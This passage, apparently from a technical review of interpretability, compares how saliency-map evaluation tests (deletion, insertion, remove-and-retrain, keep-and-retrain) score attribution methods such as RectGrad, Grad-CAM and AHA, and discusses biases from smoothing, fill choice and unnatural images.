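| D, C, B, A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.35 |

Schinagl and colleagues point out that deletion and insertion depend only on the ranking of the scores, not their sizes. The exact and exaggerated maps both give the order A, B, C, D, so they get identical results.

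Signs affect the test results only by changing the order. The unsigned map puts D before C and loses just 0.025 on each test. The positive-only map ties C and D, so its result matches the first or the second row, depending on how the program breaks ties. Either map would mislead a reader, but the error has little effect on the test scores.

Zheng and colleagues object to insertion for a different reason. They argue that in guided backpropagation and similar maps, a negative score marks information that the classifier uses, just as a positive score does. Restoring pixels with negative scores last would therefore treat important pixels as unimportant. But in a map of contributions, restoring them last is correct, so the right order depends on what a method's negative values mean.

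One proposed test avoids ranking pixels. It rescales the heatmap to the image's range of pixel values, gives it to the classifier as if it were a picture, and measures how much the evidence for the class changes in the last layer. The test was tried with guided backpropagation on a ResNet18 that was 92.47% accurate on CIFAR-10. The classifier was right more often on images whose heatmap preserved the evidence, while insertion scores were only weakly related to accuracy. But the network was trained on photographs, so a change in the output may only reflect how different a heatmap is from a photograph.

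### Retraining on the damaged images

The same worry applies to deletion. A photograph with blacked-out patches is unlike anything the network saw in training, so its score may fall for that reason alone. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from lost information.

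Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), builds this retraining in:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked t% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images, and repeat for several values of t.

In ROAR, a good ranking makes accuracy fall quickly, because the highest-ranked pixels hold information that the rest of the image lacks. Keep-and-retrain (KAR) instead replaces the lowest-ranked pixels and tests whether accuracy stays high without them, as it should if the ranking is good. Like deletion, both methods use only the rank order of the pixels.

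Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the heatmap explains, and that accuracy may not fall if the remaining pixels repeat the information in the removed ones. They tested the method on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which four contained a weak signal and all 16 contained a much stronger distractor. They removed the 12 inputs without signal first, which they regard as the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until 75% of the inputs were gone and the signal began to disappear.

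They conclude that retraining exposes the bad ranking, which is right about the data but less clearly right about the model. A linear model fitted to such data gives weight to signal-free inputs to subtract the distractor, like the classifier that subtracts the lighting. The original model did depend on those inputs, so the quick fall without retraining was partly a true result. A retrained model can subtract the distractor using the four remaining inputs.

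With retraining, strong evidence against a class also matters, because it is informative and removing it makes classification harder. A signed map ranks that evidence last, which lowers its ROAR score. This may be one reason why squaring helped in the experiments on ImageNet and two other photograph collections. The raw gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map. Averaging the squares of the noisy maps, which removes their signs, did far better than random, as did VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy maps.

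### RectGrad in the retraining tests

Kim and colleagues ran both retraining tests on CIFAR-10. They replaced 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels and trained three small networks for each fraction and method. They summarised ROAR by the area under the accuracy curve and KAR by the area above it, so lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Remove-and-retrain | Keep-and-retrain |
|---|---|---|
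| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5428 | 0.4185 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Raw gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |

For a random ranking, removing the "most important" pixels is the same as removing the "least important" ones, so the two random scores add up to 1, as they should.

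RectGrad came first on both tests, but its lead was much larger on keep-and-retrain. On remove-and-retrain, it beat gradient times input by 0.0023 and the random ranking by 0.0177. With only three networks per fraction, a lead of 0.0023 is very weak evidence that RectGrad is better than gradient times input. On keep-and-retrain, it beat DeepLIFT by 0.0546 and the random ranking by 0.1056. RectGrad is therefore better at finding pixels that are unnecessary for classification than pixels that are necessary. Kim and colleagues likewise call it an appropriate method for discarding attributions of irrelevant features.

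RectGrad's high threshold seems to matter more than its treatment of the sign, as in the random-patch test. Dropping negative values doesn't explain the lead, since gradient times input, which keeps both signs, beat guided backpropagation on both tests. DeepLIFT also keeps both signs and came second on keep-and-retrain.

In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that RectGrad and guided backpropagation had similar remove-and-retrain results. Grad-CAM and methods based on pruning the network did significantly better than both. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy with guided backpropagation or integrated gradients did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM again did well, and the paper suggests that the smoothness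 of Grad-CAM's maps may be the reason. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own method raised its results to about Grad-CAM's level.

### The advantage of smooth maps

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) examined this advantage directly. Seo also co-developed RectGrad. They compared removing scattered random pixels with cutting out a single random rectangle, using photographs of 200 bird species. Neither method uses information about a classifier. The table shows accuracy after retraining.

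| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a retrained network can learn to compensate for scattered missing pixels, but not for a large missing region such as a head. A scattered heatmap will therefore score badly on remove-and-retrain even if the original classifier uses every pixel it highlights.

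Song and colleagues then blurred finished heatmaps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the classifier, which they prove using a standard result from information theory. Yet blurring improved the remove-and-retrain score in 76 of 81 comparisons, covering three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal rates. It also improved the score on ROAD, a variant meant to reduce such distortions, in 78 of 81. The improvements were often small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, were inconclusive.

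They also give an example in which the score improves although the map loses all its information about the model. An image has two pixels, and the first one alone determines the class. The original heatmap correctly gives the top rank to the pixel each model relies on, which is the first for some models and the second for others. A replacement map that always gives the first pixel the top rank is useless for telling the models apart, but using it always removes the informative pixel, so retrained accuracy falls further.

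RectGrad's maps had the lowest total variation in the tests by Kim and colleagues, so this bias may account for part of its small lead on remove-and-retrain. On keep-and-retrain the bias should work against RectGrad, since a scattered selection of pixels preserves more information than a compact one. That makes its large lead there more impressive. But the lead could also come from the shape of the mask. If the kept pixels trace the object's outline, the new network can learn the class from that outline, whatever the pixels contain. Keep-and-retrain scores don't show how much of the lead comes from the outline and how much from the pixels' content.

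### Passing deletion and failing randomisation

Positive-only maps do well when researchers damage image regions without retraining the classifier. In their critique of the randomisation test, Binder and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an EfficientNet-B0 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They took the 30 regions with the highest average attribution in each picture, replaced them one after another with the same regions from a blurred copy, and tracked the class probability. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants lowered the probability substantially faster than the raw gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Yet guided backpropagation does worse than those three methods on the randomisation test.

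Binder and colleagues trace both results to strong activations. A region that strongly activates the lower layers tends to contribute a lot to the output, so blurring it lowers the class score. It also tends to keep contributing a lot when the weights above it are randomized, so a map that highlights it changes little.

Their theorem about random weights shows how this depends on the number of activations. If every strong activation is at least K times as large as every weak one and the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes more is at most

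1/2 − arctan(K/γ)/π, where γ = √(number of weak activations / number of strong ones).

For K = 10, this limit is 3% when the two groups are the same size, but 25% when there are 100 times as many weak activations as strong ones. The argument is therefore weaker when weak activations far outnumber strong ones.

Zheng and colleagues dispute the role of strong activations because they got nearly the same maps when they sent signals back from only the weakest activations in a high layer. This is good evidence that positive-only rules don't need strong activations at their starting layer. But the experiment changed only the backward pass, so it doesn't test whether strong activations drive the class score. Binder and colleagues' explanation of why the maps do well on deletion tests could therefore be right even if they are wrong about why the maps change little after randomisation.

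According to Zheng and colleagues, the deletion result occurs because positive-only rules add up the weights of active units. A pixel with a high score therefore feeds many active units, and removing it disrupts all of them.

A map can pass the deletion test without depending on the class. For example, given a photograph of a single dog, a method might draw the dog's outline for every class. Removing the outline lowers the score for "dog", so the "dog" map passes. The "tabby cat" map would be identical, but the usual test doesn't include it. A harder test would use a photograph of a dog and a cat, and require that removing the pixels highlighted in the "dog" map lower the score for "dog" more than the score for "cat".

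Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, estimated how much class information contributes to deletion scores by averaging each method's maps over all classes. Their vision transformer sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. With averaged maps, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random order. The score of Grad-SAM, which weights attention by its gradients, hardly changed, from 0.412 to 0.403. A deletion score can therefore depend heavily on class information or hardly at all. However, the averaged maps also used absolute gradients where the originals set negative values to zero, so averaging may not account for all of the change.

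### Unnatural images and the choice of fill

Poolpol and colleagues also repeated the deletion test, where lower scores are better, with different fills. The black and white fills were values far outside the range of the scans, and the "darkest value" fill was the minimum in each scan. Attention masking uses no fill. It removes a patch from the transformer's attention calculation, so the network never processes it.

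| Method | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When patches were blacked out, every method scored about the same as a random order, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored slightly worse. With attention masking, the best methods beat the random order by 0.176. Extreme black patches probably disrupt the network wherever they are, so the heatmap's ordering makes little difference.

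In the study by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which combines attention across layers using gradients, led with all four fill settings, and their confidence intervals overlapped each time. The fill mainly changed how well the test separated good maps from bad ones. These results support a more limited claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill. The study used one classifier, with 57% accuracy on 116 test scans, so other networks may behave differently.

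The ranking was steadier in the results that Schinagl and colleagues report for a vision transformer on ImageNet. They repeated deletion and insertion with three fills: black, the average colour and a blurred copy of the image. On insertion minus deletion for the predicted class, the ten sets of scores ranked in the same order with all three fills. But the deletion score of integrated gradients was 0.156 with black and 0.227 with blur, a larger gap than the one separating integrated gradients from the best method when scores were averaged over the fills. Scores from papers that use different fills are therefore not comparable.

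The pattern of removed pixels can also lower the classifier's confidence by itself. Anani and colleagues found that confidence collapsed even when they removed the pixels highlighted by the uninformative grid patterns that the raw gradient and guided backpropagation produce at the last layer. They attribute this to artefacts of the deletion. A steep deletion curve can therefore come from a map that contains almost no information about the evidence.

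### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Anani and colleagues also compared positive-only and signed rules at the level of pixels. They removed the pixels that their method had certified as robustly important, most important first, and tracked a ResNet-18's confidence in the correct class. LRP and RISE caused the steepest initial drop. Their version of LRP used the z-plus rule in nearly all the convolutional layers and the epsilon rule in the dense layers. It beat gradient times input and integrated gradients, which keep both signs. Because it also beat guided backpropagation, another positive-only rule, the result favours this mixture of rules rather than positive-only rules in general.

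As with the certified grid score, the gradient-based maps had almost no certified pixels, so the test had few to remove. Their curves may be flatter because the maps were unstable, not because they ranked the pixels badly.

Schinagl and colleagues report the most detailed recent scores, for a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table shows some of their scores for the predicted class, averaged over the three fills.

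| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.212 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.369 |
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.400 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.456 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.527 |

LeGrad uses the gradients of the attention scores. TIS removes sets of patches and records the output, and MDA searches for the best order of patches for each image. Schinagl and colleagues' method, AHA, is a second network trained to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. The comparison included neither guided backpropagation nor z-plus, so it doesn't settle how well positive-only rules perform on transformers.

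Deletion and insertion scores can rank maps differently. On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM had a better insertion score than unrefined AHA, 0.627 against 0.591, but a much worse deletion score, 0.275 against 0.174. Rankings can also change with the images and fills used. TIS beat MDA on the full collection, but MDA beat TIS, 0.624 to 0.565, on 5,000 high-confidence images with MDA's own recommended fills.

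On the same 5,000 images, TIS ranked the patches well, but its scores were a poor guide to how much each patch mattered. Schinagl and colleagues added ROAD, which fills the holes with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels, and MAS, which takes the size of the scores into account. TIS scored 0.543 on ROAD, compared with 0.498 for MDA, but only 0.230 on MAS, compared with 0.497 for MDA.

A high score also doesn't show that a map is specific to one classifier. Schinagl and colleagues trained AHA to explain a related transformer, ViT-B/32, and then tested its maps on ViT-B/16. On correctly classified images, the maps scored 0.650 for insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.715 when AHA was trained on ViT-B/16 itself. They still beat MDA's maps, which scored 0.624 despite being optimised directly for ViT-B/16. The two networks probably rely on much the same parts of an object, so a map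 made for one can score well on the other.

Another of their experiments shows when this matters. They retrained ViT-B/16 with a small white circle in every training picture of sunglasses, and its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. The AHA network had learned from the original classifier, and without refinement it makes maps without using the classifier. Its first map highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle. The circle appeared only as they applied up to five refinement steps, which adjust the map using gradients from the altered classifier.
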